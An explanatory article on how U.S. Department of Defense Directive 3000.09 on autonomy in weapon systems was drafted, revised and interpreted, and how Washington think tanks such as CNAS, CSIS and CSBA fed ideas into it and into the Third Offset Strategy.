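# How defense think tanks shaped official U.S. policy on autonomy in weapons systems

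## What governs autonomy in U.S. weapons, and who advises on it from outside?

Many weapons carry out part of an attack without human direction. Some missiles steer themselves toward aircraft, and some ships' guns track and shoot at whatever is flying toward the hull. The main U.S. rules on how far this may go are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012, before any other country had a formal policy on the subject, and reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update.

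Pentagon officials wrote both the 2012 directive and its 2023 revision, but much of the thinking around them took place at Washington research institutes, on commissions, and among campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons. Some people have worked both inside and outside the Pentagon. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 text and later became director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for 2023. How much of the policy is due to outsiders is open to dispute.

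### An order inside the Pentagon, not a law

The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomy in weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is a standing order from the Pentagon's leadership. It binds every part of the department, including the military services, the Joint Staff and the commands that run operations, and it covers a weapon from design through testing to use in combat. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed it, and Congress did not vote on it.

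Her successors can change the directive the same way. In 2017 the Pentagon amended the 2012 version of *DoDD 3000.09* to correct office titles and references, and in 2023 it replaced that version. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive the extra approvals that some autonomous weapons require from senior officials. Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the Trump administration was free to revise or replace the directive. In NSPM-11, a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to do so. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive instead of one every ten years, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The 90 days ran out in early September, but as of early December 2026 the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public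 version.

Congress has attached reporting duties to the directive but has not fixed its contents. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three, all from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law through which Congress sets defense policy. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days when it changes the directive, report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. A Senate bill that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described in June 2026 would go further and write some of the directive's testing rules into statute, which implies that they are not yet law. Regardless of the directive's wording, the law of war binds U.S. forces and the Pentagon must review every new weapon for legality.

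The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones, or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by the machine's sophistication. As Gregory Allen pointed out in CSIS's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a hypersonic missile that uses AI to improve its flight path is no more autonomous under the directive than one that does not.

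A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Most modern guided missiles are in this category. With the AIM-120, an air-to-air missile on U.S. fighters, the pilot selects an enemy aircraft and fires, and in the last part of the flight the missile's own radar seeker finds the aircraft and the missile steers to it. A specific target group can be one formation of tanks or one flight of aircraft, but a weapon that attacked any tank of a certain model would not qualify. Missiles that lock on after launch qualify partly because the Pentagon relies on crews' tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

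Once activated, an *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage. The Navy's Phalanx, a Gatling gun that has defended ships since 1980, is the standard example. An operator normally controls the gun directly but switches on an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can handle. The gun then engages them faster than any human could. Horowitz notes that Navy ships have relied on it in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles. Defensive systems of this sort, which shoot at objects and not at people, do not need the extra senior approvals.

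The usual example of an autonomous weapon with no supervising operator is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s. It circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and flies into the source when a signal matches. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar, and they may not know whether the area contains one. The Harpy does not need modern AI. According to CSIS, its manufacturer openly describes it as autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, calls it only "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Senior U.S. officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal weapons of this kind.

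Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about a decision "loop." With a human *in the loop*, a person selects the target, which corresponds to the semi-autonomous level. With a human *on the loop*, a person watches and can halt the attack, as with an operator-supervised weapon. With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon needs nobody after activation. Horowitz would like to drop these phrases because they imply continuous oversight that even ordinary guided missiles do not get. Usually, nobody reconsiders the shot once a missile has left the aircraft. He has a point, but the phrases are too common to avoid, and the Congressional Research Service uses them alongside the official terms.

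A weapon does not always stay in one category. Anduril, a U.S. defense company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can apparently carry out a whole attack by themselves. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still had to make the final call on each target, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends on whether people choose to let a system act, as well as on what it can do. The directive addresses part of this problem by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous when the Pentagon decides whether it needs senior approval, and by barring commanders from using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific permission.

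In another, harder case from the article, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition of a specific target group does not settle whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one. The answer determines whether a person or software chose the tanks that the swarm hits.

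### No ban, and no required human in the loop

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for every lethal attack. People often believe it does one or the other, and senior officers have made the same mistake. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be in the decision whenever the target was another human, and described that limit as "well within our current policies". Allen collected both remarks for CSIS and answered that no Pentagon policy contained any such requirement. Horowitz said the same of the 2023 version of the directive and added that his office had left out the phrase "in the loop" on purpose. He has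 an obvious stake in the directive's reputation, but anyone can check that the phrase does not appear in the text.

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the U.S. government called the term flexible and explained that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon.

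The judgment can also come well before the shot. Horowitz imagines a future autonomous aircraft that a commander sends into an active war zone to attack enemy bombers. The commander authorizes the mission and answers for the result, although nobody approves each missile. Anyone who thinks a person should approve each strike will consider this too little human judgment. Campaigners have long asked for a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal concerns.

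The belief that U.S. policy bans autonomous weapons probably comes partly from the approvals it requires. An officer who wants to field an autonomous weapon for attack, for example, needs signatures from some of the most senior people in the Pentagon, which can look like a prohibition to those lower down. By Horowitz's account, many insiders thought the old directive forbade autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to suspect a secret stock of killer robots. When the new directive came out, he told reporters that one aim was a common understanding inside and outside the Pentagon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Two years later he was still correcting the same errors in print. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a separate policy document, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on their use.

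### Who the outside advisers are

The outside advisers that matter most here are three private think tanks in Washington: CNAS, CSIS, and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA). They publish studies, hold events, and employ former officials. Foundations, individual donors, companies (including defense contractors), and governments (including the U.S. government) fund them through grants and gifts. CSIS says it takes no policy positions, so a proposal it publishes is its author's own.

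RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) do similar research and are also private nonprofits, but they run research centers that the government sponsors under long-term contracts. The Pentagon pays for most of the work those centers do for it. Officials can ask them questions directly and show them classified material, which researchers at ordinary think tanks seldom see.

Advisory boards and commissions are official bodies that can only make recommendations. Many of their members come from outside government, typically executives, professors and retired officials. The Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board advise the Pentagon, which funds them. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which was also publicly funded and reported in 2021.

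Campaign groups seek to constrain the Pentagon more than to advise it. Human Rights Watch, the most prominent on this subject, relies on private donations and accepts no government money. It belongs to a movement for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which 165 nongovernmental organizations and about 30 countries have called for, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### How an outsider can reach the policy

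These advisers have no vote, so they can influence policy only by persuading officials or becoming officials themselves. Officials draft the directive, and a senior official signs it. The working group that supports the review of individual weapons is also limited to federal employees and active-duty service members.

The easiest way for outsiders to advise on policy is to publish an idea. *Defining Autonomy*, which appeared after the 2026 update had been ordered, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right and rewriting the official definition to match. But officials can ignore a paper, and if a later rule resembles one, they may have found the idea elsewhere or thought of it themselves.

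Taking a government post is far more direct, since the outsider can then draft the policy. Horowitz is the clearest example. He left his university for the Pentagon, supervised the rewriting of the policy, and then returned to his university. But an official also has to satisfy superiors, lawyers and other offices, so the final text is never one person's view.

Serving on a commission falls between the two. Members write from outside, but Congress or the Pentagon has requested their report, so it is harder to ignore than an article. A commission need not recommend change. According to CSIS, the NSCAI and the Pentagon both concluded that the directive needed no broad rewrite.

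Think tanks also bring military officers, civil servants and company executives together at workshops, war games and private dinners, where they hear the same arguments. Participants often agree not to quote one another, which makes them franker but leaves very little evidence of what the meetings changed.

Finally, outsiders interpret the policy in public. Scharre (2023) explained the new directive on the CNAS website within two weeks of its release, and Horowitz did the same for a wider audience after he had left the Pentagon. Such explanations can matter because the policy does not define its key word and a four-star general had misread the rest. Good or bad, they can change what a program manager believes he may build, even when the text stays the same. Horowitz argued that myths about the policy were already holding back work that the directive allows, but he named no program that had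 stalled. The closest thing to an example is Pelini's counter-drone office, since defenses against drones are among the systems that can skip the senior approvals.

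## Where did the 2012 directive come from, and what did it require?

The Defense Department, not a think tank, wrote the first version of the directive. Scharre led the working group behind it as a civilian policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He joined CNAS only after the directive had come out, so in this case the ideas went from the government to the think tank.

### How officials came to write it

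Scharre served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger before he went to the Pentagon in 2008. His first concern there was getting equipment such as surveillance drones to the troops faster, rather than autonomy, according to *Robotics Revolutionary*, an interview he gave Roth for the Army's acquisition magazine.

The military had used drones and bomb-disposal robots in both wars in numbers no one had planned for. Scharre recalled on a podcast of the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, that around 2009 Pentagon offices were drawing up roadmaps for robots that would do tasks from scouting to evacuating the wounded. The planners expected the robots to become more autonomous over time, though what they meant by autonomy was "very fuzzy". Some of the robots carried weapons, and people had started asking how much autonomy they were comfortable giving those.

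The Air Force raised the question of autonomy in weapons in a 2009 plan for its unmanned aircraft. In a 2018 interview with The Verge, *The future of war will be fought by machines*, Scharre called this the first defense document to do so. Air Force planners expected that computers' speed would eventually make full autonomy attractive, and they wanted the ethical and legal discussion to begin. Elsewhere in the military, Scharre said, "full autonomy" usually meant only that a robot could get from one place to another by itself, which matters when an enemy can jam the radio link to its operator.

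The U.S. government's own account of the drafting is short. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a U.S. paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, says the working group considered the Pentagon's past use of autonomy in weapons, "including lessons learned", and possible future uses. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), another U.S. paper, explains that the definitions came from a look at existing weapons. As a result, the 2012 categories closely fit the weapons of that time.

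It is hard to tell whether outside writing influenced the directive's text. P. W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, had published *Wired for War*, a popular book about military robots, in 2009. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to use autonomy "more aggressively", as the Federation of American Scientists noted the week after the directive came out. The directive's reference list contains only other Pentagon orders, but that is normal for such documents. When the Carnegie Council asked Scharre what had drawn him into the field, the book he named was Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a work of futurism from the late 1990s.

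CNAS did have ties to the Pentagon's policy office, though. Michèle Flournoy, who co-founded the think tank in 2007, headed the office from 2009 until early 2012, and her successor, James Miller, had been the think tank's director of studies. Scharre therefore worked under people with a CNAS background. These ties are some reason for caution about assuming that influence ran only one way, but they are not evidence that the directive's wording came from CNAS.

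Movement from the Pentagon to think tanks is much easier to document than the reverse. Scharre left the Pentagon in 2013 and ran a CNAS project on the ethics of autonomous weapons from 2014. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) explained the subject to CNAS's readers in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which cites the directive and borrows its title.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is the obvious candidate for a "lesson learned." During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, this Army air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Scharre reconstructs both shootdowns in his 2018 book, *Army of None*.

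In March 2003 a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait at an angle that led a Patriot battery's computer to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's friend-or-foe signal was not working, and the Patriot could not have read it anyway, because nobody had loaded the codes. The three soldiers in the command trailer, whose older equipment could not connect to the other batteries, had seconds to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

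On April 2 the radar of a different battery showed a false ballistic missile, probably because of interference from a neighboring Patriot. The commander ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so two interceptors launched immediately, found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 nearby and destroyed it. Army investigators blamed, among other things, a culture of "trusting the system without question". Testers already knew that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had neither fixed the fault nor taught crews about it.

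Parts of the directive seem to reflect these cases. Its list of possible causes of failure includes breakdowns between people and machines and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, and it required the military services to train operators in each system's limits as well as its capabilities. But this connection is an inference, because U.S. officials named no incident in their account of the working group, and Scharre presents the shootdowns as a lesson about automation, not as the reason for the policy. CNAS (2017) published a study of the Patriot's record and its lessons for more autonomous weapons, but more than four years after the directive.

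Under the directive, a Patriot defending a base in automatic mode belonged to a class of weapons that needed no special approval. If the drafters were thinking of the Patriot, their remedy would have been better testing and training, not restrictions on that mode.

### What every weapon had to meet

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had the narrow stated aim of making failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, such as friendly aircraft. The term also covers harm to civilians beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

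The directive's best-known rule, about "appropriate levels of human judgment", was already in the 2012 version, and it applied to ordinary homing missiles as much as to drones that hunt by themselves. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Obama, was one of the officials who would have had to apply it to a new weapon. In an interview with Scharre, he wondered whether a person should decide to take the shot itself or accept the rules a machine uses to identify something as hostile. Under the second option, a person could approve a set of rules once and never see the targets.

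Other requirements were more concrete:

- A weapon had to finish its attack within the time that the commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to stop or ask an operator for further input.
- Trained operators had to be able to understand the controls easily, see what state the system was in, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures.
- The hardware and software needed protection against tampering and against an enemy taking control.
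- Anyone who authorized, directed or operated the weapon had to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The time limit restricts autonomy more directly than the phrase about judgment does. A weapon that keeps searching for a target long after the commander expected it to finish violates the rule, however accurate it is.

An annex set out the testing rules. The services had to test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and look for unanticipated behavior that might emerge in a complex environment. Any change to the system after the main operational test required a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to find out whether a software change has broken something that used to work. If the change created a new operating state, testers had to test the weapon in that state too, and the Pentagon's director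 of operational testing could order a new test of the whole system.

These rules are hard to meet, and perhaps impossible. Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could recreate a realistic battlefield with an adaptive enemy. Scharre largely concedes the point in his book, writing that no amount of testing can rule out unanticipated behavior in a complex autonomous system.

### What needed no special approval

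The drafters sorted weapons by their intended use. Three uses could go through the Pentagon's normal purchasing process with no extra signatures.

The 2012 directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons to apply any kind of force, lethal or not. If the communications link to an unmanned platform weakened or failed, its semi-autonomous weapons could attack only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. Scharre described the problem behind this condition in *Army of None* (2018), a public talk at the Carnegie Council. A drone whose link the enemy has jammed could still strike a fixed site that a person had chosen in advance, much as a cruise missile does. But it might also come across a mobile missile launcher that nobody knew was there. The directive barred it from attacking the launcher unless senior officials had approved the weapon for such attacks.

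Operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which the 2012 text called "human-supervised", could select and engage targets only for local defense against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They could defend a manned installation from a fixed position, or a manned platform from on board. They could not select people as targets. Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's land-based version of Phalanx fit this description. Scharre explained in the talk that such a gun, in full automatic mode, fires at anything that matches certain altitudes, speeds and radar signatures.

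Two of Scharre's examples show how tight the limits were. Kendall had watched an Israeli tank's protection system automatically intercept a rocket-propelled grenade, and he asked what would happen if the tank also automatically fired back at the place the shot had come from. The exemption covers intercepting the grenade but would not cover firing at the person who launched it. Scharre also describes the Sea Hunter, an experimental Navy ship that can track submarines with nobody on board. A gun that automatically repelled boarders would have fallen outside the exemption both because the ship has no crew and because the boarders are people.

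Third, the directive allowed autonomous weapons to use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment without human supervision, for example some forms of jamming against an enemy radar.

### Who had to approve everything else

For any other use, the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre describes formal development as roughly the point where the Pentagon starts to spend large sums.

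A weapon like the Harpy would have needed these approvals, and so would a 1980s U.S. Navy version of the Tomahawk missile that flew a search pattern beyond the horizon to look for Soviet ships. The Navy retired it in the 1990s. People familiar with the program told Scharre that captains had little reason to use an expensive missile to search when they did not know where the enemy was. A drone that can return from an unsuccessful search avoids that problem, so the drafters had reason to expect proposals for such weapons again.

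In the first round of approval, before development, the officials had to confirm that the design left room for human judgment, that the weapon could end an attack on time, that it had adequate safeguards, and that a credible test plan existed. In the second round, before fielding, they had to confirm that tests had shown the weapon performed reliably under realistic conditions and that crews had training and doctrine that explained its limits.

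Lawyers took part in both rounds. The Department of Defense already required a legal review of every weapon it meant to acquire, and the directive added a preliminary one before the development decision, so lawyers could find problems while the design was still cheap to change.

In cases of "urgent military operational need," which the directive did not define, the three officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements for their review, except the legal review. Human Rights Watch feared that a weapon could reach the field this way without its testing and design safeguards. Read literally, the waiver covered only the section on senior review, and the testing annex still applied to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. But the waiver removed the step at which senior officials would have checked whether the services had done the testing.

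The directive covered exports only briefly. Sales of these weapons went through the same technology-security and disclosure procedures as other arms sales, and the under secretary for policy approved the Pentagon's position on them.

### A moratorium or a permission?

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the directive on November 21, 2012. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic had released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Human Rights Watch's *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012) summarized the report's argument that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would make the law less able to deter crimes. According to Stop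 Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity* (2012), a campaign summary, some military and robotics experts expected the weapons within 20 to 30 years.

Two days was too short for the report to have shaped a policy that a working group had drafted. But because the first official policy on the subject and the first big campaign document against such weapons appeared together, people read each in light of the other.

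In April 2013, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* called the directive "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, subject to waivers. Human Rights Watch reasoned that the directive allowed such weapons to use only non-lethal force, so lethal force was forbidden by default. It saw approval by three officials as an exception to this ban and called the urgent-need waiver a "loophole within this loophole". It welcomed the supposed ban and wanted the United States to make it permanent.

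Scharre compares the same paragraphs to traffic lights. The three permitted uses had a green light, everything else had a yellow light, which meant review, and nothing had a red light. He writes that lethal autonomous weapons were not prohibited, and that one that met all the criteria could in principle be approved.

The wording favors Scharre's reading, though he had an interest in defending his own work. The paragraph on other weapons specifies who must approve them and when, without prohibiting them or setting a presumption against approval. The word "waiver" appears only in the provision on urgent need. Human Rights Watch also credited the directive with a "basic requirement" that a human be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force, but the text has no such requirement. Colonel Pelini made nearly the same mistake at the Pentagon eight years later, though he considered the supposed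 requirement an obstacle and the campaigners had considered it a safeguard.

In practice, though, the directive may have worked much as Human Rights Watch described. Kendall told Scharre that no weapon had ever been autonomous enough to trigger the review, or even "remotely close". That could mean the directive acted as a moratorium, but it could equally mean that nobody in the services wanted such a weapon, or that program managers wrongly believed they could not have one. Scharre told C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive set out how the Pentagon should review such weapons, but not the Pentagon's overall policy on autonomy and human control.

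The two sides disagreed less about defensive weapons. Human Rights Watch did not want to ban systems such as Phalanx, which it regarded as automatic because they run through a preprogrammed sequence in a structured setting. It complained that the directive governed other weapons too loosely. It asked whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons at once would meet the standard of appropriate human judgment, which the text did not settle. It warned that exported weapons could end up with abusive governments. It also pointed out that the directive did not bind the CIA, which was then carrying out its own drone strikes, though no Pentagon order could have done so.

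### The expiry date that disappeared

Human Rights Watch also worried that the restrictions would expire. The 2012 text required the Pentagon to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years. If it did not, the directive would expire on November 21, 2022, ten years after Carter signed it. The group feared that by then, investment in new weapons or pressure from countries such as China and Russia would lead officials to let the limits lapse.

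On May 8, 2017, about six months before the five-year deadline, the Department of Defense issued an amended version of the directive. The department described the changes as administrative, and the substance of the rules did stay the same, but the new text omitted the expiry clause. It also omitted the reference to the Pentagon's general instruction on directives, which the clause had cited, so the deletion may reflect a change in how the Pentagon managed all its directives rather than a decision about autonomous weapons. The policy remained in force until the department replaced it on January 25, 2023, two months after the original expiry date.

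## How did think-tank proposals become the Third Offset Strategy?

The main drafter of the 2012 directive left the Pentagon for CNAS, and Robert Work, who ran CNAS, soon left it for the Pentagon. In January 2014 the think tank published a paper on robotic warfare by Work and a colleague, which included some of the ideas he took with him. On May 1 he became deputy secretary of defense, the second-ranking job in the Pentagon. In November the secretary announced an effort to regain a military lead over China and Russia through new technology. Officials came to call it the Third Offset Strategy, and Work centered it on autonomy and AI.

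### The first two offsets

An offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an enemy's strengths, usually its greater numbers. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops as the United States and its key allies. President Eisenhower believed that matching them would cripple the U.S. economy, so he threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. The threat became less credible as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear arsenal.

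In the 1970s Pentagon officials, including Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, looked for a way to hold off the larger Soviet army without relying on nuclear weapons. They invested in guided munitions, sensors and stealth aircraft, and the Army wrote a doctrine for hitting Soviet reinforcements far behind the front. U.S. forces never fought the Soviets with these weapons, but they used them against Iraq in 1991 and won within six weeks, which many officers took as proof of the approach.

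Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) caution in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* that nobody in Eisenhower's administration called its policy an offset, and that nobody can know whether either of the first two offsets would have stopped a Soviet invasion. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a top intelligence official during the third, told them that the "myth" of the first two helped Work to inspire people. Their history also calls for some care, because RAND wrote it for a Pentagon history office and relied heavily on interviews with people who had run the third effort.

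### What the think tanks proposed in 2014

*20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014) started from the worry that the United States was losing its near-monopoly on guided weapons. Other countries, and even militias, could now fire accurate missiles in large numbers. Shawn Brimley was CNAS's director of studies and had worked on strategy at the White House. The title refers to an unspecified year this century because Work and Brimley did not want to argue about when robotic warfare would arrive.

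Work and Brimley based much of their argument on cost. The cost of each active-duty service member had risen 57 percent between 2001 and 2012, and crewed ships and aircraft were becoming too expensive for the Pentagon to replace one for one. Missile defense was also poor value, since stopping a single ballistic missile could take two interceptors at $10 million to $15 million each. They concluded that the U.S. military would shrink just as numbers began to matter again, and proposed fielding large quantities of cheap unmanned systems that commanders could accept losing. If an enemy shot down part of a swarm, the rest could carry on, whereas losing one expensive aircraft would mean losing all of its capabilities.

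They also expected consumer and business technology, rather than defense contractors, to drive the change. That would make the new weapons cheaper, but it would help other countries get them first. The paper called mainly for new thinking, experiments and research money, and did not list weapons to buy.

CNAS (2014) released *20YY* on January 22 as the first report of a multiyear project directed by Scharre, who wrote two follow-ups that year. *Robotics on the Battlefield* (Scharre, 2014) described how a single robot, having no crew, can go farther, stay longer and take bigger risks. *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (Scharre, 2014) turned to swarms, which Scharre thought could bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed. He noted that much of the technology behind swarms would be widely available, so an early lead would last only if the United States kept innovating. He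 thought the winner would be whoever worked out how to use robots best, not necessarily whoever had the best ones.

CSBA's contribution was closer to a procurement plan. Martinage (2014) argued in *Toward a New Offset Strategy* that the Pentagon should exploit fields in which it already led: unmanned systems and automation, long-range and stealthy aircraft, undersea warfare, and complex systems engineering. With these, he argued, U.S. forces could still strike an enemy whose missiles kept ships and air bases at a distance. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he also named specific weapons.

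This paper probably didn't prompt the offset strategy. Martinage published it on October 27, almost eight weeks after Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel gave a speech on military innovation, and CSBA presented it after Hagel had called for an offset strategy. Martinage had also worked under Work at the Navy, and Pentagon officials suggested to the magazine that Work, by then at the Pentagon himself, had strongly influenced the paper's analysis of his own initiative.

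### From CNAS to the Pentagon

Work's ideas predated his job at CNAS. He joined CSBA after retiring from the Marines as a colonel in 2001. There he got to know "Future Warfare 20XX", a series of war games that CSBA had developed with the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal office for long-range analysis. The games pitted U.S. forces against a large rival modeled on a rising China and made heavy use of unmanned vehicles with some autonomy. *20YY*, which CNAS published in 2014, takes its name from these games and builds on ideas that the Pentagon office had helped develop in the 1990s.

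Work became under secretary of the Navy in 2009 and CNAS's chief executive in 2013. He stayed at CNAS only about a year, but he later said the distance from the Pentagon had helped him think. Officials were also becoming more receptive. Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2014, China was building up reefs in the South China Sea, and Adm. James Winnefeld, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was already pressing the Pentagon to pay attention to Chinese weapons.

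Work told the RAND historians that the name came from Paul Kaminski, who had played a leading part in developing stealth technology and had brought the term to his attention. In a lecture that appeared on YouTube on January 22, 2014, the day CNAS released *20YY*, Kaminski described the two times the United States had used an offset strategy. Work's memory may be slightly off, because Work's own paper already mentions America's "technological offset strategy" of the Cold War. But the idea of presenting a new effort as the third offset does seem to come from Kaminski.

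By June 2014 Work and two aides had a plan to treat China and Russia as competitors, write new operational concepts, fund new technology, run more war games, and decide which new weapons to reveal as a deterrent and which to hide. Work then briefed Hagel. On November 15 Hagel signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative, with Work in charge, and said in a speech that he expected it to become "a game-changing third 'offset' strategy". He also revived a research planning program from the 1970s that Work credited with driving the second offset.

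Congress and the public heard about the strategy partly from former colleagues of Work, its author. On December 2 a House subcommittee held a hearing on it (House Armed Services Committee, *The Role of Maritime and Air Power in DoD's Third Offset Strategy*, 2014). The witnesses included Brimley from CNAS, Martinage from CSBA and Andrew Hunter from CSIS. Brimley's written testimony, *The Third Offset Strategy* (2014), cited *20YY*. In January 2015 Work spoke about the strategy at a CNAS forum, where he joked that on the record all think tanks were equal, but that CNAS was close to his heart (Work and Palomeros, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work and General Jean-Paul Palomeros*, 2015). That December the CNAS report *While We Can* (2015) praised Work and the new defense secretary, Ashton Carter, for leading the effort.

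### Five building blocks

Hagel had not said which technologies would provide the new advantage. Work named them at the end of 2015, most fully in a December 14 speech at CNAS, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy* lists his five "building blocks." Most have a recognizable counterpart in the 2014 papers.

| Work's building block | Closest idea in the 2014 papers | What changed |
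|---|---|---|
| Machines and systems that use "deep learning" | Work and Brimley expected computers to sift more data than people can process | The paper treated AI broadly; the speech singled out machines that learn |
| Human-machine collaboration, in which computers help people decide | Work and Brimley pointed out that the best chess players were teams of people and computers | Very little |
| Assisted human operations, in which machines help people perform better | Work and Brimley discussed powered suits and drugs that improve alertness | The building block was about machines, not drugs |
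| Teams of people and unmanned systems | Work and Brimley cited Navy patrol squadrons that were adding drones; Scharre proposed swarms | Very little |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under electronic attack | Work and Brimley saw autonomy as useful where radio links are fragile | The paper looked ahead to much more autonomous weapons |

The building blocks match *20YY* well, although the paper discussed eleven technologies, from 3D printing to lasers, and almost any list of promising ideas would have overlapped with it. They match the CSBA paper less well, omitting the stealthy long-range aircraft and submarines that were the most expensive part of Martinage's proposal.

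Work himself credited official studies. Pellerin (2015), writing for the Pentagon's news service, reported that he traced the strategy's building blocks to the revived research planning program and a Defense Science Board study of autonomy. The board's members had told him they could not prove it but believed that AI and autonomy were at "an inflection point". The board did not publish the study until June 2016. The study may well explain why Work centered the strategy on AI and autonomy, but he had been writing about both before he returned to government. CNAS later described *20YY* as the "intellectual foundation" of the strategy, but the similarities between the two do not establish how much the paper influenced it.

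### Who would decide to kill

In the December speech, Work said that only people should decide when to use lethal force. He made an exception for defense against attacks that come at machine speed, when the United States would want a machine that could protect it. The exception resembles the directive's exemption for defensive guns such as Phalanx.

In a speech, Work ruled out using autonomous weapons for lethal attack. This went further than the directive, which the strategy left in force and which let officials approve such weapons after senior review. The speech did not bind his successors.

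Work had been less reassuring in his paper with Brimley, which said the number of cases in which humans had to stay in the loop "will likely shrink over time". They imagined swarms that jam and deceive an enemy on their own while people approve the lethal shots, but only as one possibility, not as a limit. They also wrote that Pentagon guidelines required a human in the loop for offensive lethal decisions, but the directive has no such requirement. An endnote is closer to the directive, calling autonomous lethal force restricted outside "very narrow, human-supervised defensive roles". The acknowledgments thank both Scharre, who had led the drafting of the directive, and Horowitz, who would later oversee its revision. If they missed the mistake, it is easier to understand why colonels and generals also made it.

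The fifth building block was also cautious. Semi-autonomous weapons needed no special approval from senior officials, so the Pentagon could pursue most of Work's agenda without going through the directive's review process.

### What the money bought

Brookings, in *Technology and the “Third Offset” foster innovation*, dated the strategy's official launch to the 2016 budget request, which covered fiscal 2017. Even then, the Pentagon started no major weapons programs under the new name and mostly upgraded what it already had. RAND's historians give two reasons. An administration in its last year was more likely to get small requests approved, and Work had learned from Perry's experience in the 1970s that the services would not drop their existing programs when ordered to, but might be persuaded by some modest successes.

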